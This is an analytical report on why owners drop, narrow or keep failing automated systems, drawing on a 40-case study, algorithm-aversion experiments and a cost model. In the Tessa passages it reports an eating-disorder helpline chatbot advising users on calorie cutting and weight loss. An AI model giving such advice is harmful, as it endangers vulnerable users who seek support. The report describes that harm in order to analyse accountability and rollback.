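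Competition also makes long pauses less likely. Siddiqui reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in September that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with rival laboratories, though agreement could be difficult. A laboratory that stops alone gives its competitors time to catch up, and a joint pause carries legal risk. According to TechSpot, Altman's support for a call by Anthropic's chief executive to slow development had already helped prompt an antitrust lawsuit.

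## Forty public disputes compared: which systems were dropped, how fast, and what came next

Most people who object to an automated system have to persuade someone else to stop it. Johnson and colleagues compared 40 such disputes, from chatbots to police facial recognition, to find out what led owners to give a system up. By December 2023, owners, courts or legislators had ended the system's use in 24 of the 40 cases. The study describes well how these disputes unfold, but it is less convincing on why some systems were dropped and others kept. Older documents also cast doubt on one of its main examples of press influence, Oregon's child-welfare tool.

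### Why 24 out of 40 is not a rollback rate

Johnson and colleagues looked for systems that their owners had abandoned because of harm, and for systems that critics wanted abandoned, whatever the outcome. They began with cases they knew from research, reviewed every incident in three databases, including AIAAIC, and asked academics and campaigners for more. Because American and European cases dominated, they also searched for cases in other regions. Of the final 40 campaigns, 16 took place outside the US. They chose cases from different fields with enough public documents to build a timeline, and stopped when new cases no longer suggested new themes.

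The researchers included some systems because their owners had dropped them. This is a sensible way to collect varied examples, but it makes the 60% meaningless as a rate. If they had added ten more ongoing campaigns, the share would have fallen to 48%.

Of the 24 systems, five never went live, according to the study's published data, the *Fall of an Algorithm Case Database*. One was a facial recognition entry system that a Brooklyn landlord had planned for an apartment complex. Of the other 19, about ten only advised staff. PredPol, for example, suggested where police should patrol, and five facial recognition systems picked out possible matches. That leaves about nine that clearly lost decision authority.

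The 16 systems counted as surviving are also hard to classify. The database lists the status of three as unknown. A fourth is Galactica, a language model whose public demo Meta took down within three days, though it kept the model available to researchers. The database codes Detroit's police facial recognition as both dropped and kept, because the city banned its use on live video but the police still use it to investigate violent crime. In this report's terms, Detroit narrowed the system's use, which doesn't fit a yes-or-no count.

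### Six phases, and how Tessa went through them

Johnson and colleagues divide a dispute into six phases: discovery, diagnosis, dissemination, dialogue, decision and death. The dispute over Tessa, a chatbot run by the US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), went through all six. Tessa went live in February 2022 and answered people worried about their eating without anyone checking its replies first.

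Discovery is when critics learn that a system exists or that it does harm. In May 2023 NPR reported that the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) was closing its helpline, which nearly 70,000 people had used the year before, and promoting a chatbot called Tessa instead (WHYY, *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot*). Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had recovered from an eating disorder, tried Tessa, and it advised her on cutting calories and losing weight.

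In the diagnosis phase, critics gather evidence. With Tessa this took minutes, because anyone could type a question and save the answer. Collecting evidence is much harder when only an agency's staff can run the software. In Missouri, legal aid groups and researchers had to ask home-care nurses to fill in assessments for 1,200 patients before they could estimate what a proposed algorithm would do.

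Dissemination and dialogue happened almost at the same time. Maxwell posted her screenshots, the post spread widely, and a NEDA vice-president accused her in the comments of lying, then deleted and retracted the accusation. The decision followed on 30 May. WYSU's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that NEDA took Tessa down "until further notice" less than 24 hours after Maxwell sent it the screenshots. NEDA had announced a suspension, but Johnson and colleagues still listed Tessa as abandoned that December.

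Death covers what happens afterwards. NEDA and Cass, the company that operated Tessa, both apologised but disagreed about the cause. The researchers who designed Tessa had given it only prewritten answers. Cass later added a feature that generated new answers. Cass said NEDA's contract covered the feature, while NEDA said nobody had told it about the change. For a time NEDA had neither the chatbot nor the helpline it had been promoted alongside.

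The phases can repeat, as they did with Tessa. NEDA said it had learned of the problem on Monday night, in a statement quoted in *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot* (Morris, 2023). But WYSU reports that Monika Ostroff, who runs another eating-disorder charity, had complained in October 2022 that Tessa was sorting snacks into healthy and unhealthy. The wording quickly disappeared. Cass says it also corrected a different answer early in 2023, though NEDA's chief executive did not know which incident Cass meant.

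Johnson and colleagues count from May 2023, so they record less than a month between criticism and abandonment. Counted from Ostroff's complaint, abandonment took seven months, and the system was repaired at least once in that time. This supports their observation that complaints settled in private seldom end a system, since Ostroff's complaint led to an edit while Maxwell's led to a shutdown. However, the two complaints were not equally serious, and by May NEDA was already being criticised for closing the helpline.

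### Seven factors

To explain the outcomes, Johnson and colleagues compared systems that fell within days with those that took months or years. They identified seven factors:

- whether the people affected are users of the system or its unwitting subjects
- what the owner wants from the system
- how much else depends on it
- whether the public had notice of it
- whether outsiders can test it
- how visible the criticism is
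- how willing lawmakers and regulators are to act

The owner's purpose matters because officials who adopt an algorithm to reduce spending on care may want the cuts in hours that harm recipients. Early notice helps critics act before anyone is harmed. Missouri published its home-care algorithm for comment, outside researchers found that it would severely cut care for a large group, and the state dropped it. Outside access allowed the Gender Shades audit to measure how much the performance of commercial facial recognition varied by race and gender. Many organisations cited the audit when they later restricted the technology.

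Johnson and colleagues argue that new bans work faster than lawsuits under older laws. They write that every system stopped by executive or judicial enforcement took much longer to be dropped than the others. The Arkansas, Idaho and SyRI cases fit this claim, but their database also includes an exception, in which a Brazilian court stopped facial recognition on São Paulo's metro less than a month after criticism began.

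The other three factors, awareness, dependence and press attention, need a closer look because the study relies on them most.

### Do people know that the system affects them?

Johnson and colleagues found that algorithms in consumer products were dropped faster than those that organisations used on other people. A chatbot's users know it exists and can stop using it, but a shopper matched to a list of suspects by a hidden camera may never find out. The database supports the difference in speed. The table covers the 19 deployed systems that the database codes as abandoned, including Detroit's.

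| Time from first criticism to abandonment | Consumer products (4) | Used on other people (15) |
|---|---|---|
| Under a month | 3 | 3 |
| A month to a year | 1 | 1 |
| Over a year | 0 | 10 |
| Unknown | 0 | 1 |

The dates are rough. Tessa would move down a row if we counted from Ostroff. Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, stopped using facial recognition after a Reuters investigation in 2020, but the database lists it as abandoned in 2023, when a regulator banned the company from using it for five years. Changing both dates would narrow the gap but not close it.

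It is less clear that awareness explains the gap. If some systems lasted longer because people didn't know about them, most of the delay should come before criticism starts. But two of the four consumer products, Tessa and Twitter's image-cropping tool, ran for more than a year before the criticism in the database began, while six of the 13 other systems with a known date drew criticism within a year. The large difference comes after criticism starts, which suggests that it depends on what critics can do once they know about a system. A company may lose customers over a bad chatbot, but a person whose care depends on a state agency can't take their case to a competitor. This reading is tentative because it rests on only four consumer products, three of them chatbots.

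Britain's 2020 exam grades show that people who know about an algorithm can get it dropped quickly even when they are not customers. The pandemic had stopped exams, so an algorithm adjusted the grades that teachers had proposed for A-levels, the qualifications that largely decide university places. Every student received the result at about the same time and knew that an algorithm had been involved. Students protested in the streets, and within about a week the exam boards had withdrawn the algorithm's grades. Disabled people in Arkansas also noticed at once that their care hours had fallen, but the algorithm that set those hours lasted more than two years. Knowing about the system was probably necessary for a campaign in both places, but disabled people spread across a state had far less power than a whole year group with university places at stake.

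### What else depends on the system?

An organisation can remove a chatbot from its website overnight without disrupting anything else, but when a court rules against an algorithm that allocates care, officials have to find and train people to do the work. Johnson and colleagues call this a domino effect and advise system owners to plan and budget for a replacement before they need one.

The exam grades seem to contradict this, because university admissions across the country depended on them. But the algorithm had been adjusting grades that teachers had already submitted, so the exam boards could issue the teachers' grades instead. The number of processes that depend on a system may therefore matter less than whether something else can immediately supply what those processes need.

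The exam boards could correct past decisions, which few owners in the study did, because they knew exactly whom the algorithm had graded, each decision was a single grade, and every student had an alternative grade. A company that used software to reject job applicants would have to read the applications again to correct its decisions, possibly for jobs it had already filled.

Epic, which sells patient-record software to many American hospitals, rebuilt its sepsis model rather than dropping it. The model, launched in 2017, warned staff when a patient seemed at high risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. From 2021 outside researchers found that it was less accurate than Epic had reported and gave many false alarms. The new version used different inputs and predicted a different outcome, and Epic recommended that each hospital train it on data from its own patients.

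This was a repair, and a much larger one than most, since almost everything but the model's purpose changed. The model had only ever warned doctors and nurses, so there was no decision authority to take back, and the new version had the same role. Epic may have chosen repair partly because several hundred hospitals had the model inside software they used all day. Epic could also fix the accuracy problems that critics had found, whereas better engineering would not resolve a complaint that police should not scan faces at all.

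The result also depends on the study's rule that a product counts as abandoned if one customer drops it. Under that rule, Epic's model would have counted as abandoned if a single hospital had switched it off.

### Oregon's tool and the Associated Press

Johnson and colleagues say press coverage was often a turning point, and Oregon is one of their clearest examples. Hotline workers at the state's human services department decided which reports of abuse to investigate with help from a tool that used family data to estimate the risk to a child. Soon after an Associated Press story about racial bias, the department announced that it would drop the tool.

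The gap between the story and the department's message to its staff was 20 days, rather than the reported two weeks. Pulitzer Center's *An Algorithm That Screens for Child Neglect Raises Concerns* (2022) dates the story to 29 April, and the department told its staff on 19 May. More importantly, the story investigated a different tool, in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, on which Oregon had modelled its own. WHYY's *An algorithm that screens for child neglect raises concerns* cites a study finding that the Pennsylvania tool, acting alone, would have recommended investigating two-thirds of Black children, compared with about half of all other children reported. Oregon had added a statistical correction meant to reduce this kind of bias.

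The department denied that the coverage had influenced it. Its spokesman told Willamette Week (*Oregon Department of Human Services to End Its Use*, 2022) that it had chosen a new screening process in 2021, and that the new process could not use the old tool's scores. Documents support this account, though an agency under criticism has reason to give it. According to the Oregon Child Abuse Hotline's 2023 report, the hotline began working on new screening tools with Evident Change, a non-profit, in 2020. Evident Change's draft manual for Oregon, *SDM Screening and Response Priority Assessment Policy and Procedures* (2021), is dated November 2021, five months before the AP story.

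So the story almost certainly did not cause Oregon to look for a replacement, but it may have affected when the department dropped the old tool. The department planned to stop using it at the end of June, but the new one arrived in August, according to the hotline's report. Officials may have hurried to drop the old tool, or the new one may simply have been late. Senator Ron Wyden's questions may also have affected the timing, although Ho and Burke (2022) report in *Oregon dropping AI tool used to help decide child abuse cases* that he had also contacted the department before the story.

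Allegheny County's case further weakens the press explanation. AP had examined the county's tool directly, and the county published a rebuttal on 9 May 2022. Its web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* still describes the tool as supporting its call screeners. If press attention were the main cause, Allegheny, which was at the centre of the story, should have been more likely to drop its tool than Oregon, which had copied it. But Oregon had a replacement almost ready, while Allegheny had spent years developing its tool and advising other places on similar ones.

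Neither tool had formal decision authority. Hotline workers could disregard the score, so Oregon's decision removed a source of advice and was not strictly a rollback.

### Takaful, which grew

Jordan's Takaful programme had much more power over people's lives and survived. The country's National Aid Fund launched it in 2019, with World Bank support, to pay cash to poor households. Human Rights Watch (2023) interviewed 70 people about Takaful and other assistance programmes, including 36 applicants or families, and concluded that Takaful's method could exclude people who needed help. The fund first checked whether a household met basic conditions. An algorithm then used 57 indicators to estimate the household's income and wealth and ranked it against others. The fund could not afford to pay every eligible household, so the ranking largely determined who was paid. The government disclosed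 some indicators but not the full list or their weights.

Several large news organisations covered the findings in June 2023. Takaful had now drawn both a critical investigation and international press attention, which Johnson and colleagues associate with systems being dropped, but it was still running when they finished their study.

The case is coded as repaired, but the fund had also narrowed the algorithm's authority before the press coverage. At first the algorithm decided who would receive payments and how much they would get. In October 2022 the fund told Human Rights Watch that it had stopped using the algorithm to set amounts, after complaints that these were "arbitrary and confusing".

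Takaful has since grown under a new name, the Unified Cash Transfer programme. The Jordan Times reports that it supported 198,868 households in 2025, just over a million people. Janz and Nimeh (2025), in *Harnessing Administrative Data for Impact*, evaluated the programme partly by comparing households on either side of an eligibility threshold, a method that works only if the threshold actually affects who gets paid. They found some benefit for employment and school enrolment but little for household income or assets.

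The government also approved a plan to use the data behind the method, a national registry of applicants, for five more services, including health insurance and help with energy costs (World Bank, 2024). Dropping the method would have been difficult in 2023 and will be harder if those services come to rely on the registry.

Human Rights Watch proposed a universal system that would support everyone at key points in life. This would remove the need to rank households, but it would cost far more than a programme that covers only the poorest. With a fixed budget, Jordan needs some way to choose, and officials choosing by hand could also make mistakes or favour people they know. A narrower demand, such as publishing the weights or giving every rejected household a proper appeal, would not have required that extra money. Oregon's critics, by contrast, had asked for something the state was already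 about to do.

### What happened to past decisions and old software

Johnson and colleagues found that most owners who dropped a deployed system did not reconsider its past decisions, though the British exam boards and a settlement in Idaho were exceptions. As far as the researchers could tell, nobody rescreened rejected job applications or reviewed old child-welfare cases. Most owners paid no compensation, and none offered any for harms such as humiliation or distress.

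The software can also outlast the decision to drop it. Los Angeles police began using PredPol in 2011 and let the contract lapse in 2019. Other cities, including Palo Alto, dropped it too, but public records later showed that the company still had contracts with dozens of police departments, many previously undisclosed. The company changed its name to Geolitica and replaced the slogan "The Predictive Policing Company" with "Data-Driven Community Policing". In 2023 SoundThinking, which makes the gunshot-detection system ShotSpotter, acquired some of Geolitica's technology and was still maintaining versions of the prediction software at the end of that year.

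Several police departments stopped using PredPol, but a researcher counting products instead of departments might record no terminations, because the product survived two changes of name or owner. Los Angeles was among the departments that ended its use, and nothing in the study suggests that it reversed that decision.

After the court ruling in São Paulo, the metro and its supplier introduced another facial recognition system within the year, which they said complied with the law. The study counts the original system as abandoned, but the metro was without facial recognition for only a short time.

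Chappidi and Singh give other examples of return, including Uber's resumed testing, but not all of them show automated systems regaining authority. The new board for Malta's "Safe City" surveillance programme suggests that the government still wants the programme, but does not show that cameras are running. HireVue's removal of facial analysis changed the information that its screening software used, but not what employers let it decide, so it was a repair by the definitions used here. The change satisfied applicants who objected to having their faces analysed, but not those who objected to being screened by a computer at all.

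### Could the factors be causes?

Johnson and colleagues reasonably call the factors "relevant" to abandonment. They also write that cases that went viral were "significantly more likely" to make an owner act, but they report no statistical test. They found the factors by comparing these 40 cases, so the same cases can't also serve as an independent check on them.

The study's selection rule makes the effect of press attention especially hard to test. A case needed enough public documents to be included, so disputes that the press ignored are largely missing. Among the 40 cases, Takaful and the Allegheny tool survived press coverage, so coverage alone is not enough to end a system. But the sample can't be used to estimate how often owners drop systems that nobody writes about.

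The study also records types of harm, such as lost benefits or offensive stereotypes, but not how severe the harm was or how many people it affected. Severe failures probably attract more reporters and give owners better reasons to stop using the system. In the invented example below, owners ignore the press and drop 80% of systems with severe failures and 20% of those with mild ones.

| | Severe failures dropped | Mild failures dropped | All dropped |
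|---|---|---|---|
| Press coverage | 32 of 40 | 2 of 10 | 34 of 50 (68%) |
| No press coverage | 8 of 10 | 8 of 40 | 16 of 50 (32%) |

A comparison that ignores severity could make coverage appear to more than double the chance of abandonment even if coverage had no effect. The real effect is unlikely to be zero, since NEDA took its Tessa chatbot down within a day of a viral post after months of private corrections. But such a comparison would probably exaggerate it.

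Reliance on public documents causes a different problem. News stories record what reporters saw, and reporters are more likely to see each other's stories than a contract signed two years earlier. Oregon's plans for a new tool were in official documents, but anyone who began with the news coverage could easily miss them. The study also contains clear coding errors. The database lists Epic's model as never deployed, although several hundred hospitals used it according to the paper, and the study's account of SyRI includes details of the separate Dutch childcare scandal. A few such errors matter little to a description of typical phases, but they could change a comparison between groups of four and 15.

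Comparing PredPol's customers would be a better test. Dozens of police departments bought much the same software, so differences in the product can't explain why some dropped it and others kept it. A researcher could record the dates of each contract, critical local news story and cancellation, then check whether departments were more likely to cancel in the months after a story than departments elsewhere were in the same months. The researcher would also need each contract's renewal date, because a department that let its contract expire after bad publicity may have been planning to do so anyway.

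## Experiments and theory on dropping or keeping a failing system

In public disputes, errors, press coverage and legal pressure tend to arrive together, so it is hard to tell whether a visible error alone is enough to make people give up on a system. Experimenters can isolate the effect of errors by showing them to some people and not to others. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, did this and found that people who had seen an algorithm's forecasts were less likely to rely on it, even when it had beaten the human forecaster. But their participants could drop the algorithm for free and lost money if they chose badly. Managers usually face switching costs, and other people often bear the losses from errors.

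### People who saw the algorithm err

In the largest of the five studies, 1,036 online participants predicted how US states ranked by number of departing airline passengers. They had five facts about each state, such as its population rank, and a statistical model made forecasts from the same facts. Each person then chose whether their own forecast or the model's would determine a bonus of up to $1.

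The practice round before that choice differed between groups. Some people had no practice, and the others saw ten of their own forecasts, ten of the model's, or both, along with the right answers. *Reproducing the original findings*, an online re-analysis of the data, gives the numbers behind these percentages.

| Forecasts seen in practice | Participants | Chose the model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 267 | 54% |
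| Their own | 261 | 60% |
| The model's | 253 | 44% |
| Both | 255 | 42% |

Overall, 57% of those who had not seen the model perform chose it, compared with 43% of those who had. People's own forecasts had about 90% more error than the model's, so the average participant would have earned 49 cents with the model and 30 cents without it.

A smaller version with 410 people gave a similar result, as did two laboratory studies, with 361 and 354 people, on predicting how well MBA students would do. In the 354-person study, participants chose between the model's forecasts and a stranger's, so attachment to their own judgement can't fully explain the result. In the remaining study, all 206 participants saw both sets of forecasts before choosing. Across the five studies, 83% of the people who saw both sets had seen the model do better. Among that 83%, the drop in use persisted in three of the four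 studies that tested it, but was no longer statistically significant in the 410-person study.

Seeing the model's errors lowered people's confidence in it, from 3.75 to about 3.35 on a five-point scale in the largest study, but seeing their own larger errors barely changed their confidence in themselves. Unrealistic expectations probably contributed, since people with no practice expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got only six. In seven experiments, Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found that people also lose confidence because they often assume algorithms can't learn from their mistakes. If so, an owner who announces a convincing repair may be able to keep public support without reducing the system's authority.

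Seeing the model's errors had a moderate effect. It changed the choice of roughly 15 people in 100, and more than 40 in 100 still picked the model afterwards.

### Algorithms that people can adjust

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey later looked for ways to keep people using an imperfect algorithm. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), they asked 288 people to predict students' percentiles on a maths test and told them that a model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% used the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles.

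The size of the permitted adjustment hardly mattered. In a second study, of 816 people, 47% used the fixed model, 71% used one they could adjust by 10 or 5 percentiles, and 68% used one they could adjust by only 2. In a third study, 818 people used the model for ten forecasts, learned how far off their forecasts had been, and then chose a method for ten more. In every group, over 80% kept using the model in some form.

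Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, repeated the test with 280 people and a model that predicted bicycle rentals. The effect was much the same: 51.1% chose the model when it was fixed and 73.9% when it was adjustable. Showing some participants charts of how the model worked made little difference (63.9% chose the model with the charts and 60.2% without), though the sample was too small to rule out a modest benefit.

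These results may help explain why organisations so often narrow a system's authority instead of ending its use. Requiring staff approval gives staff some control while the software still does most of the work. But participants accepted a model they could barely change almost as readily as one they could change a lot, so an approval step with very little power might reassure staff about as well as one with substantial power. The experiments did not test whether it would reassure people such as benefit claimants, since all the participants were users of the model and none was subject to its decisions.

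People want control over other people's forecasts as well as algorithms' forecasts. In a supplementary experiment, letting participants adjust another person's forecasts raised the use of those forecasts from 21% to 41%, about the same gain as for an algorithm's forecasts.

### When people prefer the algorithm

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, seem at first to contradict all this. In one of their experiments, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received advice and guessed again. Everyone got the same advice, 163 pounds, but some believed that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from earlier participants. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the advice:

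weight on advice = (second guess − first guess) ÷ (advice − first guess)

On average, people moved their estimates 45% of the way towards advice labelled as an algorithm's, compared with 30% for advice labelled as other people's. For example, someone who guessed 143 pounds and then saw advice 20 pounds higher would move 45% of the way by changing the guess to 152. The label had similar effects on forecasts of song rankings and romantic attraction. The 119 researchers who were asked to predict the result for attraction expected people to give more weight to advice from other people.

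The two findings are compatible because Logg and colleagues never showed participants an algorithm's mistakes. Before seeing any errors, people in the 2015 studies also either leaned towards the model or were about evenly split. So people seem to trust algorithms fairly well at first and less after seeing them make errors, which is roughly the order of events before a rollback.

In another experiment, 70 national security professionals gave little weight to advice from any source, and when the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than those of ordinary participants. The people who decide whether to withdraw a system are often experts too, so studies of the general public may overstate how much these decision-makers trusted the system to begin with.

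Reviews that pool many experiments find that whether people prefer AI or humans depends heavily on the setting. They report results as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups in standard deviations. Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, combined 442 results from 163 studies. People preferred AI where they thought it more capable than humans and saw no need for personal treatment (d = 0.27), and preferred humans otherwise (d = −0.50). MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) gives the example of patients who want a human doctor even when AI identifies skin cancer more accurately. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025) found a mild average aversion to AI among consumers (d = −0.21), but describes it as dependent on context and changing quickly. According to *Interaction Context is Key* (2025), the remedies researchers have tried reduce aversion by a modest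 0.23 on average.

Newer experiments cast some doubt on the idea that people judge machines especially harshly. Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman found in *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes* that obvious errors put people off more than equally large but less obvious ones. One of their tests used a large language model on a reasoning task. After a blatant mistake, participants avoided another person much as they avoided an algorithm that had made the same mistake. The Tessa chatbot's dieting advice was a blatant error, whereas spotting the fault in Robodebt's income averaging required some knowledge of the benefit rules.

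Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025), in *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, showed 900 people identical track records attributed to an AI model, a human or a random device. People's expectations responded most to the record when they thought it was a human's. A poor record should therefore damage a human's reputation more, which is hard to reconcile with the 2015 result.

In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the general public rejected correct algorithmic advice 45.1% of the time, and participants at West Point, the US military academy, did so 44.4% of the time. According to the study, some of them may have been confident in their first answer rather than distrustful of algorithms.

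*From Tools to Agents* pools 287 results from over 119,000 people on what leads them to accept AI as a tool and as an agent that can make decisions. *Human aversion?* (2025) examines how AI agents judge human input, which could affect rollbacks if companies let agents decide when to hand a case to a person. These questions differ from whether a company will withdraw an agent that has failed.

### What the laboratory leaves out

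A participant who made the wrong choice in the airline study lost about 20 cents of their own money. A welfare official who keeps a faulty system usually loses nothing when it stops the wrong payment, because the claimant bears the loss. The official may even be safer keeping the system, since switching it off would mean admitting it had been wrong. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* describes a review that separates people who only evaluate advice from people who must decide whether to follow it. Organisations also need to distinguish the people who decide from the people who suffer the errors.

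Organisations also decide in groups, which can magnify a moderate change in individual opinion. Suppose nine managers vote independently, each as likely to back the model as a participant in the largest 2015 study. A majority would back it about two-thirds of the time if they had not seen it perform, and about one-third of the time if they had. Real managers influence each other, so the change could be larger or smaller.

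The participants also had not built, bought or defended the model. Barry Staw's experiment *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976) suggests that this matters. Business students played an executive dividing research money between two divisions of a company. Some chose which division got the first $10 million, while others were told that a predecessor had chosen. They then learned how that division had done and divided another $20 million. Students who had chosen a division that then did badly gave it about $13 million on average, compared with about $9 million from students whose predecessor had chosen it.

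Staw used the term "escalation of commitment" for people's tendency to put more into a failing course of action when they are responsible for it, apparently to justify the original choice. Students who had inherited a failing division gave it less money than those who had made the original choice. Both groups had the same facts, so the division's need for money doesn't explain the difference.

Robodebt fits this pattern, but its budgeted savings would have tempted even a minister with no part in the original decision to keep it. Personal responsibility also doesn't settle whether a leader drops a failing system. Zillow's chief executive closed a business he had built his growth plan around, while Opendoor's new chief executive responded to losses by automating further. Researchers could test the two ideas together by letting half of the participants choose the algorithm themselves, showing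 everyone its errors and then charging a fee to drop it.

### Pressure, investment and dependence

In research on business software, Furneaux and Wade's *The end of the information system life* proposed a model of "discontinuance", an organisation's decision to stop using an information system. In this model, poor performance and outside pressure push an organisation towards stopping, while money already invested in the system and other systems' dependence on it push towards keeping it.

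*An Exploration of Organizational Level Information Systems Discontinuance Intentions* (2011) used a survey to test what makes organisations intend to replace a system. They were more inclined to do so when the system lacked capabilities they needed, when support was hard to get and when it had few technical links to their other systems. Past investment did not significantly reduce the intention to replace, although both theory and the researchers' own interviews had suggested it would.

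This is some evidence that escalation doesn't explain every delay. It isn't conclusive, because managers may not notice or admit that past spending influences them, and those who intend to replace a system may not do it. Investment could also have an indirect effect, if the most expensive systems are also the riskiest to remove. The result for technical links fits the public disputes better, since Britain's exam algorithm was much easier to replace than Jordan's cash-transfer ranking.

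### A rule for withdrawal

A simple rule brings these forces together. An owner that wants to keep its own losses down should withdraw a system if:

T × (A − H) > S

A is the owner's expected yearly loss if the system keeps its authority, including running costs, compensation and lost customers. H is the yearly loss under the fallback, usually people doing the work, including their wages, delays and mistakes. T is the number of years the owner considers. S is the one-off cost of switching, such as recruitment, training and ending contracts.

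Suppose that automation costs the owner 2 million a year more than the fallback, that the owner looks two years ahead, and that switching costs 5 million. Withdrawal would save 4 million, which is less than the switching cost, so the owner keeps the system even though the fallback would do better every year. If lawsuits add 3 million a year to A, withdrawal saves 10 million and the owner should switch. Legal costs above 500,000 a year would be enough to justify switching. The table shows how other changes affect the same decision.

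| Situation (amounts in millions) | A − H | T | S | Saving, T × (A − H) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 2 | 2 | 5 | 4 | Keep |
| Lawsuits add 3 a year | 5 | 2 | 5 | 10 | Withdraw |
| Owner looks three years ahead | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | Withdraw |
| Former staff are still available | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Withdraw |
| Slower service loses 1 a year to rivals | 1 | 2 | 5 | 2 | Keep |
| Lawsuits add 3 a year, but staff have gone | 5 | 2 | 12 | 10 | Keep |

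Competition usually raises H, because a company that goes back to slower human work may lose customers to rivals that don't. It can also shorten T, since a company that expects to be overtaken within a year has little interest in savings two years away. But competition raises A when customers can easily leave after a failure.

Dismissing staff raises S, which was still low when Commonwealth Bank reversed its job cuts. An owner that dismisses everyone who knows how to do the work may later have to keep a system it would otherwise have dropped, as in the last row.

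Liability raises A by making the owner pay for harm that used to fall on others. If a system costs 1 million a year to run and its errors do 20 million of harm, of which the owner pays a quarter, A is 6 million. If staff would cost 3 million and do 4 million of harm, with the owner again paying a quarter, H is 4 million. The difference is 2 million a year, as in the starting case. Withdrawal would save the owner 4 million over two years, less than the switching cost of 5 million, so the owner keeps the system. But when everyone's losses are counted, automation costs 21 million a year and staff would cost 7 million, so withdrawal would save 28 million over two years for the same switching cost. The owner would save money by withdrawing the system only if it had to pay more than about 28% of the harm.

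### Where the rule goes wrong

The rule depends on a forecast of A, and a repair changes that forecast. The FAA relied on a forecast of this kind between the two MCAS crashes. An owner that believes its latest repair will work can therefore follow the rule and still keep a dangerous system too long.

Psychological biases can distort the other terms. Money already spent should not count towards S, because withdrawing the system won't bring it back. In the lawsuit case, a manager who added 6 million of past spending to the 5 million switching cost would compare a saving of 10 million with 11 million and wrongly keep the system. Algorithm aversion pushes owners towards withdrawal by making A look too large after a visible error. Experiments alone can't show which bias is stronger inside organisations, or whether owners withdraw systems too rarely or too often.

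The rule also compares only two options, keeping the system or withdrawing it. Narrowing a system's authority may cost much less than ending its use and still remove most of the loss. If requiring approval for the riskiest decisions cost 1 million to set up and saved 1.5 million a year, the owner would gain 2 million over two years, whereas full withdrawal in the starting case would lose 1 million.

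Some decisions about keeping or dropping a system shouldn't depend on whether it saves money. The SyRI ruling, for example, rested on the right to private life, which applies regardless of any savings.

### The errors of the people who take over

Owners can easily underestimate the errors staff will make after a rollback, because those errors have not happened yet, while the failure that prompted the rollback is visible. In the 2015 experiments, participants in every group would have earned more by choosing the model. Those who dropped it after seeing its errors usually ended up with larger errors.

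The same can happen to an agency. If software gets 5% of 100,000 claims wrong and staff would get 7% wrong, returning the decisions to staff adds 2,000 errors. The agency might still save money. Suppose each software error costs it $1,000, because the errors share one cause and lawyers can bring a single case for everyone, while each scattered staff error costs it $400. The total cost of errors would then fall from $5 million to $2.8 million.

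In Michigan, 44% of fraud findings involving staff were reversed, which suggests that falling back on staff can also work poorly in practice. However, those cases had started in the computer system.

Returning decisions to staff can sometimes be worthwhile even if they make more errors than the software. They may make smaller mistakes or correct them more quickly when someone complains, and different officials are less likely to make the same mistake about everyone in the same position. An agency can compare staff with the software before switching by giving staff a random sample of cases without the software's answers and having independent reviewers judge both sets of decisions. The sample would need to include claims the software approved as well as those it refused, because wrongly approved claimants rarely complain.
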